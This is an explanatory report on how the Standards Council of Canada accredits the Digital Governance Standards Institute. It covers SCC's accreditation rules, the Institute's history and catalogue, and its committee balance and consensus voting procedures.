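# The Digital Governance Standards Institute and its accreditation by the Standards Council of Canada

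## What does accreditation by the Standards Council of Canada require?

The Digital Governance Standards Institute (the Institute) writes Canadian standards and specifications for governing digital technology, on subjects such as health-care data and open finance. Its parent, the Digital Governance Council (2024), describes itself as a member-based not-for-profit and was called the CIO Strategy Council until January 2023. The Standards Council of Canada (SCC) accredits the Institute to develop National Standards of Canada.

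SCC, a federal Crown corporation that Parliament established in 1970, accredits the organisations that write standards, called standards development organizations (SDOs), and writes no national standards itself. A National Standard of Canada is a standard that an SDO has developed in compliance with SCC's requirements. The Canadian General Standards Board, itself an SDO, says in its *Frequently asked questions* that the designation marks the official Canadian standard on a subject. The word "official" is slightly misleading because the designation has no legal force of its own.

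Following a National Standard is voluntary unless something else makes it binding, such as a regulation that incorporates it by reference, a buyer that includes it in a procurement, or a customer that demands a certificate of compliance. The Digital Governance Standards Institute says companies may also feel pressure to follow a standard because their products must work with others, or because it is so widely accepted that alternatives won't sell, and gives the QWERTY keyboard as an example. It also warns that a company that ignores a relevant voluntary standard could face lawsuits.

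When SCC accredits an SDO, it attests that the organisation is competent to develop and maintain standards, whereas a certification body attests that a company, or one of its products, meets a particular standard. SCC's accreditation of the Institute is therefore no evidence that any company complies with an Institute standard. SCC's *Accreditation Program Manual* (2024) blurs this distinction a little by grouping SDOs with laboratories and certifiers as "conformity assessment bodies", although writing standards involves no testing or certifying.

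### The SCC Requirements and their 2025 edition

SCC publishes its conditions as *Requirements & Guidance – Accreditation of Standards Development Organizations* (the SCC Requirements). Its board approved the current edition, *Exigences et lignes directrices du CCN* (Conseil canadien des normes, 2025), on 6 March 2025. This edition replaced *Requirements & Guidance* (Standards Council of Canada, 2019) and absorbed a separate 2017 document on how SDOs adopt international standards. Both editions draw on the World Trade Organization's code of good practice for standards bodies. They list mandatory requirements in one column and guidance in another, but most clauses have no guidance.

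SCC kept much of the 2019 text but added new duties, including some on gender, technical experts and committee work. An SDO must have a process for assessing how its standards affect people of different genders, and must state in each standard whether it made that assessment. It must also give its technical experts the relevant national and international guides and take part in SCC's advisory committee of SDOs. SCC tightened the rules for the notice of intent, the public notice that an SDO has decided to develop, revise, reaffirm or withdraw a standard. The notice must now be bilingual, and an SDO may not use it to reserve a place for work it might do later. It now expires after six months instead of twelve if the project has not passed the proposal stage. SCC also changed some voting and maintenance rules.

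SCC's accreditation branch gives SDOs a transition period whenever the rules change. Another SDO, UL Standards & Engagement (ULSE, 2018), revised its procedures manual on 26 May 2026 and still based it on the 2019 edition. An SDO's manual can therefore follow an older edition than the one in force for some time.

### What the organisation itself must have

SCC accredits a legal entity or a defined part of one, provided it can be held legally responsible for all its standards work. A division such as the Institute can therefore qualify without being a separate corporation.

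The SDO must also show that it is relevant to Canada. Under the 2025 edition, it must be actively developing and maintaining standards, with suitable Canadian experts on its technical committees (the groups that draft and approve the content of standards) and adequately resourced facilities in Canada. It needs enough competent staff who know how standardization works. For continuity, it needs a stable structure, the resources to keep operating, information about its future projects, and lasting expertise. It must also keep adequate records. The clauses set no minimum head count, budget or number of experts, so a small organisation can pass, and much depends on what the assessors judge to be "sufficient".

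An SDO's written procedures matter more than its size, because nearly every later check compares its actions with those procedures. The procedures must cover how the SDO develops, publishes, distributes and maintains standards. The SDO must give a copy of them to any interested party who asks, and tell SCC when it changes them. The Institute's procedures are its Standards Setting Directives.

If an SDO belongs to the same entity as a certification business, SCC also requires it to prove that the management and policy-making of that business are clearly distinct from the standards work. SCC gives no reason, but an organisation that sells certificates has a commercial interest in what the standard requires. The SDO must provide the proof in documents (policies, organisational structure, procedures), which must show separate management functions but not separate companies. This clause is relevant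 to the Institute because the Digital Governance Council also runs a Digital Trust Conformity Assessment Program. SCC separately requires SDOs to keep committee members and standards staff free of conflicts of interest.

### Canadian need and the two official languages

Before announcing a new standard or edition, an SDO must identify a strategic need among key stakeholders, such as legislators, industry, government or consumers, and obtain confirmation that they have expressed it. It must also consider whether the standard would replace an outdated one, whether it would support a certification programme, whether stakeholders intend to move to another standard, and whether the designation should carry the prefix "CAN". SCC does not specify how many stakeholders must confirm the need, or how strongly.

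The SDO's technical committee must have Canadian representation that suits the subject. SCC's guidance gives the example of petroleum-producing provinces for petroleum standards. If an international or regional standard exists or is nearly finished, the SDO must base its own on that standard, unless it would be ineffective or inappropriate in Canada.

An SDO must publish every National Standard in English and French unless stakeholders express no need for one of the languages. The wording of the 2019 edition was stricter. It allowed a unilingual standard only where there was no need among stakeholders, users or the authority with jurisdiction, and no need related to health and safety. The exception now depends on whether stakeholders express a need, which looks like an easier test. SCC has partly offset this change by requiring the SDO to handle requests for the other language with due diligence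 and to publish both versions at the same time where it has identified that need. Under the guidance, the SDO should also actively offer language services when it decides how the committee will work. An English-only standard must carry a notice in French that no French version is available.

### How SCC resolves duplication

SDOs must try not to duplicate the work of other SDOs or of relevant international and regional bodies. The 2025 edition puts more weight on cooperation than its predecessor did, and its guidance encourages SDOs to settle complaints among themselves. For disputes that they cannot settle, SCC runs a duplication resolution mechanism, with steps and deadlines in the Standards Council of Canada's *Canadian Standards Development Program Overview* (2017):

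1. SCC publishes notices of intent weekly. Other SDOs then have 15 business days to raise a duplication complaint.
2. The SDO that issued the notice has 10 business days to answer with information on the criteria SCC will apply. It may ask for 10 more.
3. SCC leads a discussion between the SDOs within the next 15 business days, which either SDO or SCC may extend by 10.
4. SCC writes up the discussion in 5 days, the SDOs verify the text in 5, and SCC records the outcome in 3.
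5. If the SDOs have not agreed, SCC decides within 5 business days.
6. The SDOs then have 15 business days to agree on an action plan with SCC's help. SCC monitors it and reports any breach to its accreditation branch.

The process comes to 58 business days from the notice to SCC's decision, or 78 with both extensions. An SDO that loses may appeal within 10 business days if it has new evidence, and SCC answers within 15.

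The key stakeholder's need is a major factor in SCC's decision. SCC also considers whether a standard is international or domestic, how current it is, and whether a certification programme relies on it. It may allow two similar standards for a time if that makes a transition less disruptive. The power to decide was new in 2017. Under the Standards Council of Canada's *Canadian Standards Development Program Overview* (2015), the SDOs arranged the discussion themselves, and if it failed, the SDO that had objected could file a complaint with the accreditation branch. Only SDOs can start the mechanism, so a company that thinks two standards overlap has to persuade an SDO to act.

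### Assessments, suspension and withdrawal

An applicant sends SCC an application package and a non-refundable fee. SCC reviews the applicant's documents, and the applicant must correct any shortcomings before SCC schedules an initial assessment. A team under a lead assessor then interviews staff, examines records and reports any failures to meet requirements, called nonconformities. The applicant has 30 days from the report to submit a plan for correcting them and 90 days from the report to obtain SCC's approval of the corrections. A second group, with no members from the assessment team, reviews the file before SCC's vice-president for accreditation services decides whether to grant accreditation.

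Accreditation runs in three-year cycles. According to the Standards Council of Canada's *Standards Development Organization Accreditation Program (SDOAP)* (2024), assessors visit the SDO's head office every year. In the first two years they check a sample of the clauses. In the third they verify all of them, and SCC decides on reaccreditation. The SDO pays an annual fee and the cost of the assessments.

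An SDO can complete an accreditation cycle without maintaining any approved National Standards, but at reaccreditation its management must justify in writing why it submitted none and why its accreditation is still relevant. If the justification is missing or unsatisfactory, SCC has discretion to suspend or withdraw the accreditation.

SCC can also suspend an organisation that misses the deadlines for correcting nonconformities, breaks the terms of its accreditation or fails to pay its fees. It normally gives written notice and up to 30 calendar days to respond. It may suspend immediately if assessors find a major nonconformity, or if the organisation refuses a surveillance visit, brings SCC into disrepute or faces a criminal charge. Confirmed fraud or deliberate rule-breaking leads directly to withdrawal proceedings. A suspended organisation must stop presenting the affected work as accredited,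 and the suspension becomes a withdrawal if the organisation does not regain accreditation within twelve months.

The organisation may appeal to SCC's chief executive within 30 calendar days, but the suspension stays in force during the appeal, and SCC's governing council makes the final decision. SCC announces suspensions and withdrawals on its website but does not make the reasons public.

### Self-declaration status

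Until 2017, the Standards Council of Canada (SCC) verified every standard before a standards development organization (SDO) could call it a National Standard of Canada. SCC then introduced self-declaration status to deliver standards faster. An SDO with this status declares that a standard complies and applies the designation without prior approval. SCC checks a sample of the SDO's projects afterwards.

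To be eligible, an SDO must have gone through assessments for at least one full accreditation cycle, and the latest assessment must be no more than 12 months old. It applies through its SCC account manager and pays a fee. The 2025 edition then sets six criteria:

- SCC has already approved at least five distinct standards from the SDO as National Standards of Canada.
- Those standards are representative of the SDO's fields of work.
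- SCC refused the designation to none of its standards for non-compliance during the previous cycle.
- The SDO has paid its accreditation fees on time.
- It has resolved every nonconformity from the last assessment.
- No complaint or appeal is open against any of its National Standards.

A new SDO therefore needs about three years and five SCC approvals before it can apply the designation without SCC's approval. This status lasts for a term aligned with the accreditation cycle. SCC may suspend it if the SDO stops meeting the criteria, leaves serious nonconformities unresolved, is the subject of a complaint that SCC has investigated and upheld, or changes its operations in a way that harms its ability to produce competent standards. The 2019 edition stated that an SDO could lose the status for failing the criteria, but did not list the other grounds. Under both editions, an SDO that loses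 the status must immediately stop applying the designation without SCC's approval.

The status is optional. An SDO without it can remain in good standing but has to submit each standard to SCC and wait for approval. The 2025 edition does not list what the submission must contain, but the Standards Council of Canada overview of 2015 did. The SDO uploaded evidence of Canadian need, its work programme, a list of the international standards it had considered, and the report on any duplication dispute. It also provided evidence that participation had been open, that the committee was balanced and geographically suitable, and that the committee had approved the text. The submission also included the notices of intent and public review and the evidence on languages. If SCC had questions, the SDO had three business days to reply. The SDO could publish after it received an approval letter.

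### Procedure and technical content

Every item in that file documents a step in the process, and none would enable SCC to judge whether, for example, a set of security controls protects the data it is meant to protect. The technical committee is responsible for technical content. The SDO must conduct an additional review after the committee's final approval, but only to check compliance with the SCC Requirements. Small corrections also reflect this focus on process. In May 2026, for example, ULSE amended its manual after an audit recommendation that it define the "preceding period" in its work programme as three months.

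Some clauses do govern the content of a standard. SDOs must express requirements in terms of performance where possible, use metric units, and avoid creating unnecessary barriers to trade. They must also run a process that minimises the risk of anyone using a standard to mislead consumers. Under SCC's guidance on that clause, a standard should contain current and accurate technical information. The SDO is responsible for ensuring this, and SCC does not repeat the technical work. The 2025 edition also requires every National Standard to state in its opening pages that users are responsible for judging whether it suits their purpose.

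## How did the CIO Strategy Council become an accredited standards body, and what has it issued?

*Digital advocacy non-profits join forces to address barriers to scaling* (Mann, 2019) reports that the CIO Strategy Council began in 2017 as a forum for chief information officers and chief innovation officers from government and industry. The Ottawa Business Journal's *KNBIA's Jenna Sudds spearheads new national CIO Strategy Council* credits the idea to Alex Benay, then the federal government's chief information officer. Benay co-chaired it with Jim Balsillie, former co-chief executive of BlackBerry. The council's first executive director, Jenna Sudds, found it shocking that Canada had no such council when many other countries did.

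The CIO Strategy Council's roughly 20 early members came from government, banking, oil and gas, food manufacturing and technology. They met every two months to compare practices, and they planned to advise on procurement, study new technologies and write Canadian technology standards where none existed.

### Accreditation in 2019

Keith Jansa, then the CIO Strategy Council's vice-president of standards and innovation, led the design of its standards process and the work to get it accredited, according to a biography on GCcollab, a federal government wiki. In its 2018–19 annual report, the Standards Council of Canada (SCC, 2019) described an ongoing working relationship with the CIO Strategy Council and profiled it among the innovators SCC was supporting. SCC's leaders wanted early standards for artificial intelligence (AI), big data and data governance, and gave the CIO Strategy Council's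 accreditation as an example.

The exact date of accreditation is uncertain. SCC's annual report places it in the fiscal year that ended on 31 March 2019, but the Global Government Forum's *Canadian CIO group publishes national AI standard* (2019) places it in April. The CIO Strategy Council's description of itself, reprinted by CIPS (2021), a Canadian society of computing professionals, gives only the year 2019.

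SCC most likely accredited the CIO Strategy Council in early 2019, perhaps near the end of March, and the April date may be that of the announcement. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Special Examination Report* (2019), delivered to SCC on 27 March 2019, counted ten accredited SDOs, while SCC's annual report counted eleven. The auditors' ten already included the plumbing association that SCC accredited in the same year, so the CIO Strategy Council was probably the eleventh.

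### The first standard

In October 2019 the CIO Strategy Council published CAN/CIOSC 101, *Ethical design and use of automated decision systems*. The council told the Global Government Forum that the work took a year and involved more than 100 experts and thought leaders. If that is accurate, drafting began around October 2018, months before the accreditation.

The standard set minimum requirements for protecting human values when an organisation buys, deploys or uses AI systems. It covered risk management, ethics, deployment, maintenance and monitoring, and was meant for companies, governments and non-profits. It drew heavily on the AI principles that the OECD had issued that May. Jansa argued in IT World Canada's *Canada's CIO Strategy Council publishes national AI standards* that international principles called for openness and transparency without defining how to achieve them. The standard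 was meant to fill that gap with a management process that organisations could follow and outsiders could test.

The organisation called it the world's first consensus-based standard on the subject, though that claim depends heavily on what counts as "consensus-based". Benay hoped that Canadian banks and governments would eventually refuse to buy technology that did not comply with it.

In May 2020 the organisation published another standard, CAN/CIOSC 100-2, on third-party access to data. Jansa said in Research Money's *New national standard for data governance published* that such standards would have helped with the privacy concerns around Sidewalk Labs' "smart city" project in Toronto, which the company had just cancelled.

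### The change of name in 2023

On 30 January 2023, Jansa and Balsillie announced at a members' meeting that the CIO Strategy Council had become the Digital Governance Council. In its release, the renamed council described four lines of work: an executive forum, trials of new technology, standards and certification (Digital Governance Council, 2023). It created the Institute, with its own chair, to take over the standards work.

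The accreditation appears to have carried over from the Council to the Institute. The Council described the Institute as accredited on the day it announced the new body, which left no time for a new organisation to go through the assessments of the Standards Council of Canada (SCC). SCC also seems to have treated the change as a change of name. It still displays a January 2021 notice of intent for a standard on online voting, with a note about the new name. According to a second note, "the responsible SDO" updated the designation and title in December 2024.

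The Institute published a new edition of a National Standard in July 2026, and its website still described it as accredited that August. Both facts suggest that the accreditation remains in force, but they come from the Institute itself. Readers can confirm its status in SCC's online directory of accredited organizations, which is the authoritative record.

### Separation from the certification business

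The Council certifies organisations against digital governance standards, and its own division writes standards of this kind. Biometric Update's *Digital governance continues to firm up in Canada with new frameworks* describes one product, a trustmark for data integrity and security that the civic engagement platform PlaceSpeak helped pilot.

The Digital Governance Standards Institute's *Request for Recognition as a Standard Setter* (2024), an application to a US regulator, includes the Institute's rules and the Council's charter. Under its Standards Setting Directives, the Institute has no authority over certification and no direct responsibility for it. Staff must also keep standards documents and certification documents in separate folders.

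The Council and the Institute are less separate in their leadership. Their chairs form an executive committee, which appoints the Council's chief executive and the Institute's executive director and delegates the running of both bodies to them. When a chair leaves, the chief executive appoints the next one in consultation with the sitting chair. In May 2024 the chief executive, Jansa, also chaired the Council's Impartiality Committee, and another director chaired its Certification Committee.

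This arrangement can satisfy SCC, which does not require separate companies. Still, the Council's description of the Institute as an "independent division" is generous, because the Institute shares a chief executive with a certification business.

### What the designations mean

The Institute publishes several kinds of document, and only some are National Standards of Canada. The Standards Council of Canada's *Flexible Standards-Based Strategies and Solutions* (2021) describes most of them and gives a typical development time for each:

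| Designation | Kind of document | Typical time | National Standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAN/CIOSC | Standard issued under the old name | 18–24 months | Yes |
| CAN/DGSI | Standard issued or renamed since 2023 | 18–24 months | Yes, once published |
| DGSI | Standard without the national designation | Not given | No |
| DGSI/TS | Technical specification: a fast-track document for a field that has no suitable standard yet | 9–12 months | No |
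| DGSI/PAS | Publicly available specification: a document that a sponsor requests and a steering group of experts oversees | 6–9 months | No |
| DGSI/WA | Workshop agreement: best practices that participants settle in open workshops | 2–6 months | No |

Only an accredited SDO can produce a National Standard, but any experienced developer, accredited or not, can produce the last three kinds. The Institute's accreditation is therefore weak evidence of how it made them. For example, a technical specification needs only limited peer review, and public comment is optional. Plain DGSI standards, such as those on vote tabulators and electronic poll books, are probably what the Standards Council of Canada calls "Consensus SDO Standards", which accredited SDOs also develop.

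SCC recommends a National Standard where a technology is mature and speed is not the main concern. But the Digital Governance Standards Institute has used National Standards for AI and other fast-moving subjects, and it advertises a process "measured in months rather than years". Its first standard took about a year, compared with SCC's typical 18 to 24 months.

The Institute's document labels can be misread. A catalogue in its application to the US regulator listed DGSI/WA 126, a workshop agreement on AI vendors to financial institutions. In the covering letter, the Institute called the same document "DGSI 126" and cited it among its standards, so someone who read only the letter could easily have taken it for a full standard. A CAN prefix on a draft can also mislead, because the Institute assigns it at the start of a project, long before the document has passed public review or a final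 vote.

### The history of standard 101

CAN/CIOSC 101 kept its original prefix for some time after the renaming. CPA Ontario's *Key Digital Governance Standards*, a guide for accountants that mentions events of December 2023, still uses the old prefix. By August 2024, the Institute's catalogue listed the standard as CAN/DGSI 101, with the same title.

The title then also changed. The Digital Governance Standards Institute's *Work Program* (2026), for July 2026, lists CAN/DGSI 101 as *Ethical Design and Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small and Medium Organizations*. The new title names a broader technology. In 2019 Jansa had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" because the authors wanted a precise definition that covered no more than they intended. The new title also limits the users to small and medium organisations, whereas the 2019 edition was for organisations of every size,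 including governments. A contract or policy that cites "standard 101" without an edition could therefore refer to either of two rather different documents.

The standard is under maintenance and has been at stage 90.92 since 23 June 2026. In the international system of stage codes, this means that a review ended with a decision to revise it, so another edition is likely.

### The catalogue

The Institute's catalogue of August 2024 contained 32 documents, of which 24 were National Standards. Three of the other eight were technical specifications, one was a workshop agreement and four were plain DGSI standards. The Institute has since added at least four National Standards:

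| Subject | August 2024 | Added since |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance | 8 | 1 |
| Cybersecurity | 3 | 0 |
| Digital trust and identity | 3 | 1 |
| Health data | 2 | 0 |
| Privacy and access to information | 2 | 0 |
| AI and automated decisions | 1 | 0 |
| Biometrics | 1 | 0 |
| Connected cities | 1 | 0 |
| Digital skills | 1 | 0 |
| Procurement | 1 | 0 |
| Open finance | 1 | 0 |
| Online voting | 0 | 1 |
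| Regulatory sandboxes | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **24** | **4** |

The Institute published the data governance addition, which covers human research, jointly with the Human Research Standards Organization, according to Lexpert's *Digital Governance Standards Institute releases human research data governance standard*. Lexpert's *New standard on digital trust, identity, credentials, wallets approved* reported that the identity addition is a code of practice. The standard on regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled settings where regulators let companies test new products, has already been reviewed. The Institute's *Reaffirmed National Standard Continues to Support Regulatory Innovation and Emerging Technologies* announced that it would stand for another two years. The 2026 work program lists the online voting standard as under maintenance.

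The total is therefore about 28, assuming that the Institute has withdrawn none since 2024. The starting figure is also slightly uncertain. The 2024 catalogue included CAN/DGSI 100-8, on where data is stored and who controls it, but the 2026 work program lists a public review that began in November 2024 and publication in July 2026. The later dates may belong to a second edition, or the Institute may have listed the standard too early.

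Twelve more documents were in development in July 2026, nine of them with the CAN prefix. They include standards on digital wallets, technology in homes for the elderly, and AI that supports clinical decisions.

### Commissions from SCC

In December 2019, less than a year after accrediting the CIO Strategy Council, SCC also became its customer, engaging it to write a National Standard for CyberSecure Canada, according to Electrical Industry's *New Standard in Development to Protect Canadian SMEs Against Cyberattacks* (2019). CyberSecure Canada, a voluntary federal programme, certifies small and medium-sized businesses for basic cyber security. SCC had received funding to develop the programme and ran it with the federal industry department and the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency.

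The standard became CAN/CIOSC 104, *Baseline Cyber Security Controls for Small and Medium Organizations*. The plan was to turn an existing set of controls from the government's cyber security centre into a standard that was cheap and easy to follow and that covered incident response plans, automatic software updates, strong authentication, backups and encryption. The Institute published the standard under its new designation, CAN/DGSI 104, on 2 July 2026.

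SCC also engaged the organisation to write a technical specification for digital credentials, which people use to prove their identity or qualifications online. This became DGSI/TS 115. SCC called the project a "National Technical Specification", but the specification is not a National Standard of Canada.

These commissions make SCC a customer as well as an accreditor, and the two roles can conflict. SCC should be ready to suspend an SDO that breaks the rules, but suspending one that is writing a standard for SCC would disrupt SCC's own project. SCC's vice-president for accreditation services, who decides whether to grant accreditation, also publicly promoted the cyber security commission. Under the Institute's Directives, the holder of that post hears the final appeal on procedural complaints.

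A new SDO has to wait about three years for self-declaration status, so SCC would also have had to approve any National Standard that the organisation finished before about 2022, including one that SCC itself had commissioned.

The safeguards that apply to every SDO also apply here, such as annual assessments, duplication complaints and public comment on drafts. SCC's focus on procedure also limits how far its interest as a customer could shape the text, and the Auditor General examines how SCC is managed. None of these checks removes the conflict that arises when SCC assesses an organisation it has hired.

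### Recognition outside Canada

The Institute has used its accreditation as a credential abroad. In an application to the US regulator, it said that it is a recognised submitter to ISO/IEC JTC 1, the committee through which the two main international standards bodies write information technology standards. This status, formally called "PAS Submitter", allows the Institute to propose its own standards for publication as international ones. It is unrelated to the DGSI/PAS label that the Institute puts on some of its documents. In the application, the Institute did not name any of its standards that had become international by this route.

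On 26 August 2024 the Institute asked the regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), to recognize it as a standard setter under the bureau's Personal Financial Data Rights rule, which concerns consumers' access to their own financial data and their right to share it with other companies. The rule required a standard setter to be open, balanced and transparent, to work by consensus and to offer appeals.

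SCC's accreditation gave the Institute no automatic standing under the US rule, so the Institute had to argue each point from its own Directives. It wrote that Americans could join its committees for free, and cited an agreement to collaborate with the Financial Data Exchange, an industry body with US and Canadian members. Its main technical evidence was CAN/DGSI 110-1, a standard on how customers experience open finance, including how they give and withdraw consent. It is unclear whether the CFPB ever ruled on the application.

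### The "only accredited body" claim

The Council's charter describes the Institute as Canada's only accredited standards body "solely focused on digital technology and management". The Council made a similar claim in its 2023 release, and the Global Government Forum reported one in 2019.

The claim became harder to defend on 15 August 2024, when IEEE SA (2024) announced that SCC had accredited it too. IEEE SA, the standards arm of the world's largest professional organisation for engineers, can now submit its standards for adoption as National Standards of Canada. SCC said it particularly valued IEEE SA's expertise in autonomous and intelligent systems and in telecommunications, which overlaps with the Institute's field. Eleven days later, the Institute sent the CFPB its charter with the claim unchanged.

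Taken literally, the claim is probably true, because IEEE SA also works on energy, mobility and the life sciences and so is not solely a digital body. But the claim depends almost entirely on the word "solely", which does not fit the Institute perfectly either, because its catalogue includes a specification for companies' impact statements and a standard on the terminology of land-use planning.

The Institute is not the only accredited source of digital standards in Canada. On 31 March 2019, before the CIO Strategy Council had published anything, there were 3,143 active standards under SCC accreditation, about a third of them in electronics, information technology and telecommunications.

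## Who writes and approves a standard?

The Digital Governance Standards Institute's Standards Setting Directives (the Directives) govern each step from proposal to publication. The seventh edition, approved in May 2023 and revised editorially in May 2024, appears to be the latest public one. It is slightly behind SCC's rules. For example, it still allows a project 12 months to reach a first working draft before the Institute must issue a new notice of intent. Where the Directives cite an SCC document without a date, the latest edition applies, which limits the problem. Even so, the Institute's *Use of biometrics for authentication* (2025), a draft standard, still cited the 2019 edition of the SCC Requirements in November 2025.

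### From proposal to project

Anyone with an interest in a subject may propose creating, revising or withdrawing a standard. The proposal goes to the Standards Policy Committee, which sets the Institute's priorities and approves new work. Institute staff act as the committee's secretariat and must give it enough information to decide. The committee applies SCC's tests of Canadian need, duplication and language. If it approves the proposal, it assigns the work to an existing technical committee or creates one. It also appoints the technical committee's chair, whom any stakeholder may nominate.

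A proposed standard can go to an existing committee or a new one, and the Digital Governance Standards Institute's work program for July 2026 has examples of both. CAN/DGSI 144, a proposed standard on systems for verifying digital governance, passed the proposal stage in May 2026 and went to the existing committee on data governance. A standard on technology in homes for the elderly went to a new committee, the Institute's nineteenth.

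The Standards Policy Committee does not vote on the technical content of a standard, but it sets the standard's review cycle, decides whether to withdraw it after publication, and approves the technical committee's interpretations of the text. The policy committee's chair decides whether to publish a correction. If the error is technical, the technical committee's chair must first consult the members and submit a proposal.

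### Who may join

Under the Council's 2024 charter, its members may sit on the Standards Policy Committee. Only organisations operating in Canada can join the Council, and membership costs C$20,000 a year plus tax unless the Council's executive committee decides otherwise. Anyone else who wants a seat pays a fee that the Institute's executive director sets. The chair of the Institute also chairs the Standards Policy Committee and may limit it to "a reasonable number of persons".

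Technical committees are free to join, have no size limit and are open to any interested party. A small charity can help write a standard, submit a proposal and nominate a chair at no charge, but it has to pay to vote on whether the Institute should write that standard.

The Directives require a balance of interests on technical committees but not on the Standards Policy Committee, so companies from one industry could in principle hold most of its seats. They could not rewrite a draft, but they could keep a project the industry disliked from reaching a ballot by declining to start it.

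Even free membership takes time, which large companies can spare more easily than consumer groups can. In the French text of its 2025 requirements, the Standards Council of Canada (SCC) expects a standards development organization to show that it tries to overcome a lack of resources for participation, but does not expect it to pay consumer representatives from its operating budget. The Digital Governance Standards Institute makes it easier to take part by working mostly online. Each committee meets by video and has its own channel in a Slack workspace, where members exchange documents, comment and answer polls.

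The application to the US regulator lists participants that agreed to be named, including the payment network Interac, the Hospital for Sick Children, the City of Guelph, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and many small consultancies. The list suggests a broad range of interests across the Institute, but it does not show who sat on which committee.

### The four interest categories

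The Directives sort the members of a technical committee into four interest categories. SCC uses similar ones and defines them as follows:

- **Producers** mainly make, promote, sell or distribute the product or service.
- **Users** represent its end users, including consumers, and have no part in producing or distributing it.
- **Regulators** are public bodies that regulate the product or service or enforce the rules on it.
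- **General interest** members have relevant expertise but no role in producing, distributing, directly using or regulating it.

The Institute's third category, "Government / Regulator", is broader than SCC's. A ministry that only buys software would probably be a user under SCC's definition but could count as government at the Institute. Each technical committee adapts the categories to its subject and must make its definitions available on request. Many organisations fit more than one category, so their classification could determine whether a committee is balanced. A bank that builds its own identity system, for instance, is both a producer and a user.

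No category may equal or outnumber the other three combined, so a committee of 30 can have at most 14 producers. This numerical limit is the Institute's own; the Standards Council of Canada (SCC) requires only that no single category can dominate the voting. The Institute's rule sets no minimum for any category, so a committee of 14 producers, 14 officials and two academics would comply without including any users. An SCC assessor could still object, because the Directives require the committee to identify whose participation it needs for balance and the staff to recruit participants.

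A meeting also needs a quorum that is balanced across the categories. The Directives set no minimum number, so on a literal reading four people, one from each category, could hold a meeting. Those four could not approve a standard for a larger committee, because approval requires the support of more than half the participants.

Open membership makes balance harder to maintain. If 40 vendors joined a committee with 20 other members, the committee would break the balance rule, but it could not turn the vendors away. It would have to recruit more people from the other categories or find a way to limit who votes.

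### Funding, patents and conflicts of interest

The Directives list three sources of money for standards work:

- membership fees
- support from industry groups, governments or individuals interested in a standard
- sales of standards and other publications

The Institute probably earns little from sales, because people can download its published standards for free. Its work therefore depends mainly on members and on sponsors of particular projects, but how much each group contributes is not public. The Digital Governance Council put its full 2025 annual report in a members' portal, and the published highlights contain no funding figures.

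A sponsor may also join the technical committee that writes the standard it is paying for. The Directives neither forbid this nor require the Institute to disclose who funded a particular standard. The sponsor would still have only its own vote, and its category would be subject to the balance rule.

Participants must disclose from the outset any patent or pending application they know of that may affect the work, including patents held by others. If applying the standard requires a patented invention, the patent holder must sign a statement agreeing to negotiate licences on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. If the holder refuses, the standard cannot include the invention. The Institute publishes a list of the declarations it receives. It does not require holders to license their patents for free, so a standard that is free to download could still cost money to implement. SCC also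 requires a technical reason for including a patented element, a condition that does not appear in the Directives.

The conflict-of-interest rule requires anyone involved in developing a standard, including staff, to disclose any real or perceived conflict and withdraw immediately from the discussion or activity. SCC defines a conflict as having several interests, financial or otherwise, one of which could affect the person's motives. Taken literally, this would remove most producers, who join a committee because the standard affects their business. The rule is presumably meant to cover only interests beyond those a member openly represents, but the Directives do not define that limit.

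### The five conditions for consensus

The secretariat prepares the drafts, and the chair tests for agreement by online poll, recorded vote or letter ballot. When a draft is ready, the chair has the secretariat issue a final call for comments, which includes the public review. The committee may vote during or after the call, but it cannot reach consensus until it has dealt with the comments.

The Institute sets five conditions for consensus, and SCC's 2025 edition sets the minimum for every SDO:

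| Condition | SCC's minimum | The Institute's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Support across the committee | More than 50% of voting members vote in favour | More than 50% of participants vote in favour |
| Support among votes cast | At least two-thirds, excluding abstentions | At least two-thirds |
| Limit on negative votes | None | No more than one-quarter of votes cast |
| Comments | The committee considers all comments and replies where appropriate | The committee has dealt with all comments, including those from the public |
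| Objections | The SDO handles negative votes under its own procedures | The committee changes the draft or gives the objector its reasons for not doing so |

SCC has a different first test for joint Canadian–US standards: more than half the voting members must cast a vote, and abstentions count.

The limit on negative votes makes the Institute's rules stricter than SCC's. Suppose that a committee has 30 participants, of whom 17 vote yes, 7 vote no and 6 do not vote:

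- 17 of 30 participants is 57%, which passes the first test.
- 17 of 24 votes cast is 71%, which passes the second.
- 7 of 24 votes cast is 29%, which exceeds the Institute's limit of 25%.

The draft would meet both of SCC's thresholds but fail at the Institute. It would pass there if four of the six non-voters voted yes, or if one opponent changed sides, because 6 of 24 voters opposed is exactly one-quarter.

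If only yes and no votes count as cast, the Institute's approval threshold is effectively three-quarters. At least 75% of the votes must be positive for no more than 25% to be negative, and that already satisfies the two-thirds test.

Abstentions could change this result, because the Directives do not define a vote "cast". Suppose four of the six non-voters formally abstain and give reasons. If the Institute counts those abstentions as votes cast, the 7 negative votes are exactly 25% of 28, and the draft meets the limit. But the 17 positive votes are then only 61%, so the draft fails the two-thirds test unless the Institute follows SCC and leaves abstentions out of that calculation.

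Under SCC's rules, a negative vote must also come with reasons, or it counts as not cast. If two of the seven opponents in the example gave no reasons, 5 of 22 votes (23%) would be negative, and the draft would pass.

The stricter limit protects minorities, but it also gives them more power to block drafts. Under the Institute's rules, any bloc with more than a quarter of the votes can veto a draft. If all 30 participants voted yes or no, that would take eight opponents, compared with 11 under SCC's two-thirds rule. SCC warns in its guidance that sustained opposition should not amount to a veto for any party.

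### The ballot on standard 103-0

In August 2025 the Institute published CAN/DGSI 103-0:2025, its code of practice on digital identity. Biometric Update's *Canada adopts national digital identity standard to advance trust, interoperability* reported that Technical Committee 4 had approved it. According to Lexpert, the approval came from a 16-member "balloting group" of five producers, five government representatives, three users and three general interest members. More than 160 experts had contributed.

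The group met the balance rule, since no category had more than five of the 16 seats. But the Digital Governance Standards Institute promises on its website that "all members have a vote", and the Directives do not mention balloting groups. If all the contributors had counted as participants, the standard would have needed at least 81 votes in favour, more than a group of 16 could cast.

If the Institute used the same template for 103-0 as for its November 2025 draft on biometrics, the 160 were probably the committee itself, not mostly people who had only sent comments or advice. The draft's introduction has blanks for the number of "thought leaders and experts" who make up the technical committee, and for the make-up of "a Technical Committee formed balloting group". The blanks also suggest that balloting groups are routine, and not only for very large committees. Biometric Update's *Canada's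 DGSI seeks feedback on national biometric authentication standard* put the biometrics committee at just 20 members.

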